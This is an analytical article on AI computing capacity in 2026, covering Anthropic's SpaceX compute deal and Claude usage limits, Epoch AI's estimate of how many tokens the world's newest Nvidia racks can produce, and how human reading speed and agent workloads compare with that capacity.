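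Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity until May 2029, a total of nearly $45 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. The agreements cover capacity at both Colossus sites, according to SpaceX's securities filing, quoted by Willison (2026).

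About six weeks after the complaints of late March, Anthropic had withdrawn the restriction that caused many of them. Amodei said on stage that the SpaceX deal was meant to raise limits for Pro and Max subscribers, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026). The new chips seem not to have been the only reason for the increase, since it took effect on the day of the announcement, while SpaceX was to deliver the capacity gradually during May and June. Anthropic may already have had some of the chips, or it may have felt able to use its reserves once it knew that more were coming. It also gave some of the credit to its other recent deals in the announcement.

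The weekly caps did not change on 6 May, and free users got nothing, as gentic.news noted. Subscribers who were already using their full weekly allowance could use it up sooner but couldn't do any more work each week. On 13 May, Anthropic temporarily raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50%.

### July to September 2026: a rise that was also a cut

Anthropic kept extending the temporary increase. In July it moved the end date to 19 August, according to its *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026). The increase applied only to Claude Code. Limits did not change for ordinary chat with Claude or for Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks.

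On 18 August Anthropic extended the increase again, to the end of the month. According to Vonk, a Claude Code user, the company said it hoped to make the higher limit permanent, but that strong demand might make capacity tight in the coming weeks. By then Vonk was regularly scheduling heavy work for just after the weekly reset, when a full allowance let an agent spend two hours on a project. Habits like this can create new peaks in demand if many subscribers' allowances reset at the same time.

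Eleven days later Anthropic announced that it would permanently raise the standard weekly limits by 25% from 14 September. In the same thread, which Reece (2026) quotes in full, it added that this was a 17% reduction from the current level. Both figures are correct because their baselines differ. In *The Raise That Is a Cut*, paddo (2026) sets the old standard limit at 100, which makes the temporary limit 150 and the new permanent one 125, a sixth below the temporary limit. For a subscriber who used the whole allowance and paid the same fee, each token became 20% more expensive.

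Even so, subscribers were better off than in April. The weekly limit was a quarter higher, the five-hour limit had doubled, and usage at peak hours no longer counted more heavily against the limits. Because the five-hour limit had risen more than the weekly one, a subscriber could now use up the weekly allowance in five full sessions instead of eight. The changes therefore did more for people working in bursts at a keyboard than for work that runs all week, which usually comes from agents.

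The limits did not hold down total use of Claude for long. Anthropic's revenue rose by about 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, even though the peak-hour restrictions lasted for more than a month of the second quarter. Revenue is an imperfect measure of use, but prices were falling, so the number of tokens probably rose at least as fast. Revenue grew by another 47% in the third quarter. The slowdown could reflect a lack of chips, cheaper rivals, or the difficulty of more than doubling a very large business every three months.

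### Capacity in Anthropic's securities filing

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its plans to sell shares to the public, and on 2 November it added its third-quarter results. In the first version, it told investors that its ability to develop and offer its models depended on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Companies have to warn investors about almost anything that could go wrong, so the figures are more informative than the warning.

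In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing power under short-term commitments. The company said this "currently costs significantly more" than comparable computing under multi-year contracts, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. This spending and $2.0 billion of charges for a donation programme were the main reasons Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculates in *Anthropic, Amended* that computing and infrastructure cost 58 cents per dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents the quarter before.

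The short-term contracts therefore made up about half of the $9.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing. Anthropic says it buys such capacity "during periods of high demand" and plans to replace it with cheaper long-term capacity later. In the spring, Amodei had reportedly preferred losing customers to buying too much capacity, but by the summer the company was paying a premium, and accepting a loss, to serve more of them. It still cut the weekly limits in September, which suggests that even $5 billion of extra computing did not meet subscribers' demand at a flat fee.

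But Anthropic used most of its computing for purposes other than serving customers. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 it spent $2.4 billion on producing tokens for customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. The larger figure may include the smaller one, since their sum looks too high compared with the company's quarterly accounts. Either way, customers received only a fifth to a quarter of the computing, measured by cost. If their share was a fifth in March, Anthropic could have served 70% more use, roughly the gap that Amodei described, by raising it to about a third. That would have left about a sixth less computing for research. The shortage that customers experienced therefore resulted partly from Anthropic's decision about how much computing to reserve for future models.

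Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion in the coming years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. It can't count on all of that capacity. According to Cape Fear Advisors, about $214 billion depends on conditions such as a supplier raising money or obtaining permits, or falls under contracts that one side can cancel. The filing includes a warning that capacity under contract "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered".

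The SpaceX capacity is available now, but Anthropic could lose it at short notice. The two companies signed further deals between May and October, and Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is delivered. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can end the deals with 90 days' notice, so the first part of the capacity could be gone by early April. Claude's subscribers might then face tighter limits again, but SpaceX or another customer could still use the chips.

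## How many tokens the world's AI chips can produce

Chips that Anthropic gave up would still count toward world capacity. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's supply of Nvidia's newest chips could produce 500 million to 20 billion output tokens a second. The estimate depends far more on a few assumptions than on the number of chips, and a reader can work through most of the calculation by hand.

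### One model on 48,000 racks

Different models need very different amounts of computing per token, so Epoch AI's estimate assumes that every chip runs the same one, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot. At the time, it was the most capable open-weight model on Epoch's index. Because anyone can download it, its size and design are public, unlike those of Claude or GPT-6 Astra. It has a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token.

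The estimate covers Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, the newest it had sold in quantity by the end of 2025. It assumes they are all in racks of 72, each wired to work as one machine. That makes 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks, or about 3.5 million chips, with roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. A GB200 rack can perform 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second and move 576 terabytes a second in and out of its memory. A GB300 rack calculates one and a half times as fast and has more memory, but moves data in and out of it no faster.

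Three kinds of request represent all AI use. Each produces 1,000 tokens of output, from an input of 8,000, 25,000 or 128,000 tokens. The shortest represents general use and is a little longer than the average that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, found in 100 trillion tokens of its traffic. The other two represent agents, whose requests include much more text. Every user must get at least 35 tokens a second, about the speed at which GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model that spring, was answering.

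### Prefill and decode

Inference has two stages. In prefill, the rack processes the input, and in decode, it generates the output token by token. In both stages, the chips do arithmetic and fetch data from memory. They can do both at the same time, so Epoch AI assumes that each stage takes as long as the slower of these two tasks.

In prefill, the arithmetic takes longer than reading from memory. Each of the 32 billion active parameters needs one multiplication and one addition per token, so an input of 8,000 tokens takes 512 trillion operations, or 0.7 milliseconds on a GB200 rack. Attention, the step that relates each token to the other tokens in the text, brings the total to about 1 millisecond. Meanwhile, the rack reads all trillion parameters from memory, which at half a byte each is 500 gigabytes and takes 0.87 milliseconds. The rack reads them only once for all the requests it is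 processing together, but the arithmetic grows with every request. With several hundred requests, the arithmetic takes several hundred milliseconds, while the reading still takes about one.

During decode, by contrast, the rack has to read the 500 gigabytes again for every token it writes, so writing 1,000 tokens takes at least 868 milliseconds, whether the rack is serving one user or hundreds. It must also read each user's KV cache, the intermediate results that the model saves for every token during prefill so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. For an 8,000-token request to Kimi K2.6, the cache takes up about 280 megabytes, and reading it 1,000 times adds about 0.5 milliseconds per user.

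The arithmetic of decode takes only about 0.3 milliseconds per user for all 1,000 tokens. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can move data in and out of memory, limits decode. Kimi K2.6 therefore benefits from compressing its stored context. The compression roughly quadruples the arithmetic of attention during decode, but it is well worth it because the chips have much less data to read.

### Why gains stop at about 869 requests

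The requests that a rack processes together form a batch. The rack reads the parameters once per step for the whole batch, so a larger batch shares each read among more users.

Providers also overlap the two stages. While decode keeps the memory busy, the arithmetic units have time to spare, and the rack can use it to start reading the next batch of inputs. Engineers call this chunked prefill. With it, the time for one full cycle is no longer prefill plus decode. It is the larger of all the arithmetic and all the data movement. For a batch of B requests, Epoch AI gives these totals in milliseconds:

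- **arithmetic:** 1.0B for prefill + 0.5B for decode = 1.5B
- **data movement:** about 1 for prefill + 868 + 0.5B for decode = 869 + 0.5B

Data movement and arithmetic take equal time when the batch size, B, is 869. In smaller batches, data movement determines the total time, and each extra request adds little to it. Once the batch is large enough that arithmetic takes longer, doubling the batch doubles the time.

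| Requests in the batch | Time for one cycle | Output tokens per second, whole rack | Output tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 919 ms | 109,000 | 1,088 |
| 400 | 1,069 ms | 374,000 | 935 |
| 869 | 1,304 ms | 667,000 | 767 |
| 2,000 | 3,000 ms | 667,000 | 333 |

A rack with 869 users produces six times as many tokens as one with 100, with only a modest slowdown for each user. Beyond that point, adding users slows the answers without increasing total output. A provider that sells fast replies has to use smaller batches, which reduces total output. This is probably part of why OpenAI's Ultrafast setting uses up a subscriber's allowance so quickly.

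The article's intermediate figures don't all agree. Its text gives the arithmetic of decode as 0.3B, but its formula uses 0.5B. Calculating from the model's size gives a little under 0.3B, with 0.09B for the parameters and about 0.19B for attention. With 0.3B, the gains from larger batches would continue up to a batch of about 1,090, and a rack could produce at most 770,000 tokens a second instead of 667,000. The article also gives 610,000 in one place and 640,000 in another, from a more detailed version of the model in which the two stages overlap less perfectly. The 610,000 figure fits the article's total best. If each GB200 rack produces 610,000 tokens a second and each GB300 rack produces 50% more, all 48,000 racks produce 36 billion, as the article says. The lowest and highest of these figures differ by about a quarter, which is small next to the other uncertainties.

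### From theory to measured speed

No chip sustains its rated speed. To find out how far real systems fall short, Epoch AI used InferenceX, a public collection of speed tests run by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Each result comes with its settings and logs, and anyone with the same hardware can repeat the test, according to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*.

Epoch used 111 runs on Nvidia chips of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same design as K2.6. For each run, it predicted how long a user would wait for the first token and for each token after that. It adjusted three numbers until the predictions matched the measurements as closely as possible. The best fit was 65% of the rated speed for arithmetic, 30% of the rated speed for moving data, and a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds for every decode step. The 30% looks low because it also accounts for the time chips spend sending data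 to one another, which the formulas leave out.

The 65% figure raises the arithmetic time for each short request from 1.5 milliseconds to 2.3, which limits a GB200 rack to about 430,000 tokens a second. Epoch AI's detailed model gives 400,000. If a GB300 rack produces one and a half times as many tokens as a GB200 rack, all the racks together could produce about 23 billion tokens a second, compared with the published total of 20 billion.

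The other two numbers change how large a batch has to be. Reading the parameters 1,000 times now takes 2.9 seconds instead of 0.87, and the fixed delays add another 5 seconds. A rack would need a batch of more than 10,000 requests to make each request's share of that nearly 8 seconds of fixed time small enough, and each user would get only about 35 tokens a second, the slowest speed the estimate allows.

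Speculative decoding gets around much of this. A small draft model guesses the next several tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one step. The large model keeps the guesses that match what it would have produced and skips the steps needed to generate them. Good versions make decode about three times as fast at a given batch size. In the simple formulas, a rack could then reach its ceiling with about 1,500 requests at a time, and every user would get a quick answer. The ceiling doesn't change, because checking guesses saves no arithmetic. Epoch AI puts the overall gain at 1.6 to 2 times for systems still below the ceiling, and thinks most large providers already use the technique.

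The calibration is weakest for the cases that matter most. Before the adjustment, the formulas overestimated real speed fivefold on average. They were more accurate for runs with high output, but even the largest runs of these models used far fewer chips than a full rack of 72. InferenceX's fixed-length tests also stop at 8,000 tokens of input. The figure for short requests therefore involves some extrapolation, and the figures for agents involve much more.

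### Why long inputs lower the ceiling fortyfold

With 25,000 tokens of input per request instead of 8,000, the world's newest racks could produce 6 billion tokens a second, but with 128,000 they could produce only 500 million. The chips, the model and the length of each answer are the same in every case.

The fall comes from reading longer inputs. An input of 128,000 tokens is 16 times as long as one of 8,000, so passing it through the model's parameters takes 16 times as long, about 11 milliseconds instead of 0.7. Attention, which relates the tokens to one another, grows faster. Sixteen times as many tokens make 256 times as many pairs, so the time spent on attention rises from 0.3 milliseconds to about 75. In total, a rack needs 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic for a short request and nearly 90 for a long one, though both produce 1,000 tokens. This rough estimate gives a fall of about sixtyfold,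 compared with fortyfold in the detailed model, because any rounding error in the 0.3 is also multiplied by 256.

Larger batches stop helping once arithmetic becomes the limit, which happens at smaller batch sizes when inputs are longer. According to Epoch AI, the gains from batching stop at about 130 requests for inputs of 25,000 tokens, compared with 869 for shorter inputs.

The picture changes if the count includes the input:

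| Input per request | Output tokens per second | Input and output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | about 160 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million | about 65 billion |

If input and output tokens are both counted, the ceiling falls less than threefold when the racks serve agents. Output alone falls to a fortieth because nearly all of the racks' work goes to reading input. This matters for comparisons with demand because companies that announce how many tokens they process almost always seem to count both.

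### How many tokens the world uses

Google has published the largest figure of any single company. In the spring of 2026 its models were processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, or 1.2 billion a second, across all its products, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter worldwide, or about 5 billion a second.

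Most of the later figures cover only part of the world's use. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that Google's model APIs, through which it sells tokens to developers, handled nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2026. China's use had passed 500 trillion tokens a day by June, according to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). OpenRouter was routing 137 trillion tokens a week in early September, according to EconoTimes' *Seven Crypto-Native AI Providers Processed 226 Billion Tokens a Day in October* (2026).

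| Whose tokens | Period | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Google, all products | spring 2026 | 1.2 billion |
| Google, model APIs only | July to September 2026 | 0.53 billion |
| China | March 2026 | 1.6 billion |
| China | June 2026 | over 5.8 billion |
| OpenRouter | early September 2026 | 0.23 billion |
| Whole world (Exponential View) | cited in May 2026 | about 5 billion |

These numbers don't fit together well. The March figure for China, from TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026), implies that Chinese use rose more than 3.5-fold in three months. That is possible, since agents were spreading quickly, but a change in what the count covers seems at least as likely. *Future generations of AI systems will continue to accelerate* (Amir, 2026) covered a report in November that still put the world total at five billion tokens a second, less than the June figure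 for China alone. If that June figure is right, the world total was at least 7 billion tokens a second by mid-2026, counting only China and Google.

Token totals are also a poor measure of how much people get out of AI. When Google announced 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* objected that the number mostly reflects computing effort, not real usage or practical value. For agents, it may not reflect computing effort well either. An agent that sends 100,000 tokens of earlier work with each of 50 steps adds five million input tokens to the total, although the chips may have processed most of that text only once and reused the results.

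Even so, on Epoch AI's assumptions, the newest racks alone could have handled all the world's AI use several times over, agents included. Epoch compares the 5 billion tokens the world uses with the 20, 6 and 0.5 billion the racks could generate from short, medium and long inputs, and concludes that there was enough capacity at least for short and medium inputs. But the 5 billion very likely includes input tokens, so the better comparison is with the right-hand column of the table of ceilings. The 5 billion is about 3% of what the racks could process with short or medium requests and 8% with the longest ones. Even 7 billion would be no more than 11%.

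China offers a rough check on such a high ceiling. Since 2022, about 10% of the world's AI computing power has ended up there, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI. If that tenth can process 5.8 billion tokens a second, all of the world's computing power could process at least 58 billion with the same mix of models and requests. That is a little under the lowest of the three ceilings, as it should be, because China's chips surely don't run at full capacity all day. Chinese companies may also rent chips abroad, which would weaken this support for the ceilings, and they may rely more on small models. Even so, China's figure is hard to reconcile with a world limit of only a few billion tokens a second, input included.

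Demand could also rise if more people used AI as heavily as today's heaviest users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which Epoch AI converts to about a million output tokens per employee per day. Apple reportedly lets some of its software engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, enough for 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and in 2025 about 47% of developers used AI daily, which suggests about 14 million daily users. If they each used as much as Meta's average employee, they would need about 200 million output tokens a second. At Apple's limit, they would need 4 billion. The racks could supply 4 billion a second with inputs of 25,000 tokens, but only an eighth of that with inputs of 128,000. The 4 billion figure is a generous estimate of demand because it assumes that all 14 million people would use as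 much every day as one rich company allows some of its engineers.

### Agents that reuse what they have read

The estimate assumes that chips process all of the input for every request from the beginning. But most of what an agent sends at each step is the same as before, and a provider that has stored the earlier context only has to process what was added.

Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, built a benchmark from 393 recorded sessions in which SemiAnalysis staff used Claude Code. They removed the text, kept the lengths, the pauses and the pattern of reuse, and replayed the sessions on different chips. In the runs with DeepSeek V4, a large Chinese open-weight model, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. One in ten had more than 272,000 tokens of input. So the longest of Epoch's three requests is not an extreme case for programming agents, at least at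 a firm of heavy users. But well-configured systems could take more than 90% of the input in these runs from storage.

Reuse on that scale would raise the ceiling for the longest requests perhaps five- to eightfold, from 500 million output tokens a second to between 2.5 and 4 billion. If a rack already holds 95% of a 128,000-token input, it has to process only 6,400 new tokens, though it must still relate each of them to everything that came before. By the same rough sums as above, the arithmetic for the whole request falls from nearly 90 milliseconds to about 11. Reading the stored context during decode still takes about 8 milliseconds, and since chips reach a smaller share of their rated speed when moving data than when doing arithmetic, memory bandwidth can now become the limit. This is probably what Epoch AI has in mind when it describes long requests as mainly limited by memory, although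 in its own model, without reuse, arithmetic limits them.

Stored context takes up fast memory. A 128,000-token session with Kimi K2.6 fills about 4.5 gigabytes, so a GB200 rack has room for fewer than 3,000 such sessions. An agent that is waiting for a test to finish still occupies memory without producing tokens. When the fast memory is full, the provider must either move some sessions to slower memory or delete them and process the text again later.

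Quilici and colleagues found that Nvidia's B300 chips, running 384 sessions at once, had 91% of the input already in fast memory. The B200, which has a third less memory, had only 73% there with 196 sessions and fetched most of the rest from slower memory. In one test with DeepSeek V4, using slower memory in this way gave 82% more output than reading the text again. In a run with another model on GB200 chips, the system reused only 29% of the input when it could have reused 96%, because the software sent sessions to chips that did not hold their context.

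Software changes alone can therefore change how many tokens the same chips can produce. Changing how one system alternated between reading and writing raised its output on the agent benchmark by 141%, but also raised the median wait for the first token from 36.5 to 59 seconds. An estimate based on the software of early 2026 was probably too low for agents within months.

### Larger models, training and the other chips

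Running a more capable model, however, would lower the total. Kimi K2.6 scored about as well on Epoch AI's index as GPT-5 had in August 2025, but eight points below GPT-5.5. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the best closed models are, so price is the only clue to how much computing they use. GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6. Epoch guesses that half of OpenAI's price was profit, before development costs, and that Moonshot sold at close to cost. If so, GPT-5.5 used a little under four times as much computing per token, and the racks could have produced about 5 billion tokens a second with it for short requests, instead of 20 billion.

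The newest models may be larger still. Quilici and colleagues use Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, as a stand-in for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which they believe is about the same size. A model of that size needs nearly three times as much memory for its parameters as Kimi K2.6, more than one server with B200 chips can hold. The extra arithmetic it needs depends on how many parameters it uses for each token.

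But most of the tokens in Google's or China's totals don't come from models like these. Google puts AI summaries in ordinary search results and, as Rijo notes, has since October offered free users of its Gemini app only Flash-Lite, the app's lightest model. A company short of chips can serve more people by giving them a smaller model, which shows up as growth in its token count. The ceiling is lowest for the best models working on long tasks, and a world total is a poor measure of those.

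The estimate assumes that every rack serves customer requests day and night. That is right for a physical maximum, because a company could stop training at any time, but no frontier developer operates this way. Research and development takes about 60% of AI companies' computing, according to the reports Heim cited.

The estimate leaves out 60% of the world's computing power, including Google's and Amazon's own chips and older Nvidia ones. Adding them would raise the ceiling to up to two and a half times the estimate if they served tokens as efficiently as the new racks, but many don't. In the AgentX tests with DeepSeek V4, Nvidia's older H200 kept up with newer chips on cost when it served few sessions at a time, but ran short of memory when it served many. The 60% figure is based only on peak arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, introduced in November 2026, also accounts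 for memory and the connections between chips.

If only 40% of the new racks serve customers, every request goes to a model that needs as much computing power as GPT-5.5, and no other chips exist, the three ceilings fall by a factor of about nine, to 19, 17 and 7 billion tokens a second, including input. World use of 5 to 7 billion would still fit, but with long inputs there would be no spare capacity for busy hours. These combined assumptions are too harsh, since they ignore reuse, small models, more than half of the world's computing power, and everything Nvidia has sold since the end of 2025. Total AI use was most likely well below what the world's chips could have produced.

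Individual companies still ran short. In July 2026, Pichai (2026) told investors in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that Google was still "supply constrained", although it designs its own chips and processes more tokens than any other company that publishes a figure. OpenAI and Anthropic were turning away work that same year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that much of the world's AI computing power is not in use at the leading developers. A chip that someone else is renting for another purpose can't serve a customer who wants Claude at that moment.

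## Whether people's pace or chips run out first

People who only chat with AI run out of time long before the world runs out of chips. With agents, chips run out first, because one person can start many agents and they don't have to wait for anyone to read their output. Both results follow from simple division, using people's reading speed and Epoch AI's three capacities for the newest racks: 20 billion output tokens a second with short inputs, 6 billion with medium ones and 500 million with long ones.

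### What a billion readers would need

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants. Adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute, and most read between 175 and 300. According to a review that Brysbaert cites, nobody can read more than 1,000 words a minute without losing much of the meaning. At three quarters of a word per token, the average reader takes in about 5 tokens a second, or roughly 150,000 tokens in an eight-hour working day spent only reading.

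A billion people reading AI output at the same moment would therefore need about 5 billion tokens a second. The racks could supply four times that many with short inputs and slightly more than 5 billion with medium ones. With the longest inputs they could supply only a tenth of what is needed, but few people attach a novel's worth of text to every question. Neither Brysbaert nor Epoch AI makes this comparison. At 35 tokens a second, the lowest speed Epoch AI considers acceptable, a model writes a 1,000-token answer in 29 seconds. The reader then needs more than three minutes to read it, and in that time the chips can write answers of the same length for six other people.

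Far fewer than a billion people use chatbots at the same time. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) projected that people would spend 36 billion hours in generative AI apps in the first half of 2026, and counted about 23 billion hours on generative AI websites in the first quarter. That averages about 8 million people in the apps and 11 million on the websites at any moment. If all 19 million were reading continuously, they would need about 95 million tokens a second, or 0.5% of the short-input capacity.

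People spend little time using AI apps. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) reports that ChatGPT users average about 215 minutes a month, or seven minutes a day, while Claude users average 120 minutes a month and Gemini users 100. Daily averages are higher when they include only people who open an app that day, but the highest, Claude's in January 2026, was 34.7 minutes (Fortune, 2026). To use up the short-input capacity by reading, everyone on earth would have to read AI text for 12 hours a day.

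Sensor Tower's hours probably leave out the AI summaries in Google's search results. Epoch AI estimates that all of Google's products together were producing about 130 million output tokens a second in spring 2026, if each came with eight tokens of input. Adding all of those output tokens brings the total to just over 1% of the short-input capacity. Hidden reasoning tokens matter more, but they would have to outnumber visible ones by about 200 to one for the 19 million chat users to need the whole capacity.

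Images are a better counterexample, as OpenAI's shortage in March 2025 showed. Making an image presumably takes far more computing than generating the few tokens a person could read in the time it takes to look at it. OpenAI could also use only its own chips, not the world's. The margin is therefore wide for text worldwide but much narrower for images at one company.

### What agents would need

An agent that writes 35 tokens a second without pause produces as much text as seven people can read in the same time. Because it also runs at night, it writes about 3 million tokens in 24 hours, as many as 20 people could read in a working day. The table divides the three capacities among readers and among agents. Its last column divides the agents' time equally among the 1.2 billion people who were using ChatGPT each week in September 2026.

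| Input per request | Output tokens per second | People reading at once | Agents writing at once | Agent time per ChatGPT user per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 4 billion | 570 million | 11 hours |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 1.2 billion | 170 million | 3.4 hours |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 100 million | 14 million | 17 minutes |

The last two rows fit agents best, judging by SemiAnalysis' recorded programming sessions. Reusing stored context could raise the last row's capacity to between 2.5 and 4 billion tokens a second, enough for 70 to 115 million agents, which is still fewer than one agent for every ten ChatGPT users.

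Real agents pause while a program runs or a web page loads. If they generated tokens only a third of the time, the racks could serve three times as many agents, provided all their stored context fitted in memory. But 35 tokens a second is slow. When Epoch AI checked, Claude Opus 4.7 ran at 40 to 45 tokens a second and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 50 to 60. At 60 tokens a second, the figure in the middle row would fall from 170 million agents to 100 million.

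None of these corrections changes the order. People's available time limits conversation, search summaries, tutoring and anything else they read as it arrives, while chips limit the work that agents do unattended, such as long programming jobs or research. Chips become the limit at a fairly low level of agent use, since one agent working for half a day for each ChatGPT user would already need more than the medium-input capacity. In 2026 total use was probably still well below both limits, because most people had not started to use agents in this way.

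### Use per person at Meta and OpenAI

At a few companies, use per person already far exceeds what anyone could read. Meta's monthly total of 60 trillion tokens comes from "Claudeonomics", a leaderboard an employee built to track colleagues' AI use, according to *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026). Epoch AI puts output at about 1 million tokens per employee per day, assuming 25 input tokens for every output token. That is over six times what a person could read in eight hours. A ChatGPT user who spent the average seven minutes a day reading would read just over 2,000 tokens.

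The heaviest user on the leaderboard used 281 billion tokens, 400 times the average. At the same ratio of input to output, producing that user's output would take about 120 agents writing day and night. OpenAI's heaviest internal user used 210 billion tokens in one week in March. That week's output alone, perhaps 8 billion tokens, would take one person about 50 years to read without sleeping.

Some of this was waste. Employees could earn leaderboard titles such as "Token Legend", and Munis reports that some kept agents working for hours to raise their totals. Wasted tokens still use as much chip capacity as useful ones. They also show that people can use a great deal of AI with little attention.

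OpenAI's own staff shifted to agents within months. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of how people use OpenAI's Codex, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median employee in a legal role 13 times as many. Codex, rather than ordinary chat, produced 99.8% of OpenAI employees' output tokens, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026). OpenAI reports that by June the top 1% of the company's daily Codex users were regularly generating more than 60 hours of agent work a day, which requires running several agents at once.

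OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges developers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Epoch AI calculates that $300 pays for about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 and the input that goes with them. At that price, $600 a day pays for about 10 million output tokens, over 60 times what the researcher could read in a working day. OpenAI's models have different prices, so the ratio is approximate.

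OpenAI also measured how long agents ran. For every eight-hour day that a person worked in its research organisation, agents ran for about 25 hours (3.1 such days), roughly equivalent to one agent per researcher running around the clock. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked.

Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (October 2026) measured growth in the researchers' use, valued at those prices. Twelve monthly doublings make a 4,096-fold increase, so growth at this rate cannot last long. Epoch AI puts the staff of all the frontier developers at around 10,000 people. If each used 10 million output tokens a day, together they would need 1.2 million a second, about one five-thousandth of the medium-input capacity of the world's newest chips. After a year of monthly doublings they would need 4.7 billion a second, nearly four fifths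 of that capacity, even if none of them read any faster.

Most people use AI far less than this. A survey of 5,000 Americans, listed on Yafah Edelman's profile page at Epoch AI, found that the median ChatGPT user sent 36 messages a month in 2025, up from 14 in 2023, and that the top 10% of users sent 63% of all messages. Johnston and colleagues found that even among Codex users, only a little over 10% had three or more agents running at once at some point in a week. The number of Codex users, though, had grown more than fivefold in six months. AI company staff get early access to models and don't pay for them, so their figures are better evidence of how much one person can use than of how much most people will.

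The amount of work done also doesn't rise in proportion to tokens. Epoch AI used AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would have needed to produce the work of 41 core contributors to Codex's public code. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimate exceeded 24 hours for 8% of the contributors' days, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. People's output has risen, but by much less than the 50-fold increase in tokens.

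### Seven million "digital workers"

The number of agents doesn't measure how much work they get done. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware for about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. A digital worker is the computing needed to match what one person does in an eight-hour day, on tasks that AI can already perform. Since AI could not do everything in a typical job, the estimate did not mean that 7 million people could be replaced.

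Epoch AI first estimated how many tokens OpenAI produced each day, once from its hardware and once from its usage. For the hardware estimate, it calculated that OpenAI was serving models with the equivalent of roughly 480,000 H100s, enough for about 10²⁵ operations a day. It guessed that GPT-5 needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives between 10 and 100 trillion tokens. For the usage estimate, it multiplied 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day by 4,000 tokens each and added a quarter for developers' use, which gives 20 trillion. The combined median was 19 trillion.

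The larger disagreement was over how to convert tokens to workers. One method was to treat a model's token as worth the same as a token of human thought. At 240,000 tokens a day per worker, 19 trillion tokens equal 80 million workers. The other method was to use the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for software tasks that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had measured. Eight hours of such work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, so the same 19 trillion equal only 2.4 to 24 million workers.

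The results differ because GPT-5 needed between 3 and 33 times as many tokens for an hour of programming as a person is assumed to think in an hour. Programming agents use tokens to read files, try things and start again. Other kinds of work can take fewer tokens than a person would need. Epoch notes that this is true of translation, where GPT-5 uses far fewer. Any estimate of the number of workers therefore depends on the kind of work, which is a good reason to take the wide interval more seriously than the single estimate of 7 million.

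OpenAI also could not have run 7 million digital workers on top of its existing business. The 19 trillion tokens were mostly ChatGPT's answers, so moving all of that computing to agents would have left none for ChatGPT. Comparing chips with brains gives a much lower estimate. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, OpenAI's 10²⁵ operations a day equal those of only about 100,000 people. That method provides little information about actual tasks, and Epoch's use of measured tasks seems better.

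Since then, OpenAI has added many more chips, and agents have taken over much of the work that chat did in 2025. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who had asked for at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Digital workers can therefore stand in for people on many more tasks, which matters more for the economy than a change in the number of digital workers.

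Epoch's conversion from software tasks also works for the world's newest racks, because Kimi K2.6, the model in Epoch's capacity estimate, scored about as well as GPT-5. The racks' 6 billion tokens a second with medium inputs equal 65 to 650 million workers, and their 500 million tokens a second with long inputs equal 5 to 54 million. The racks could perhaps match all of the world's software engineers on tasks that suit the model, but probably not all office workers.

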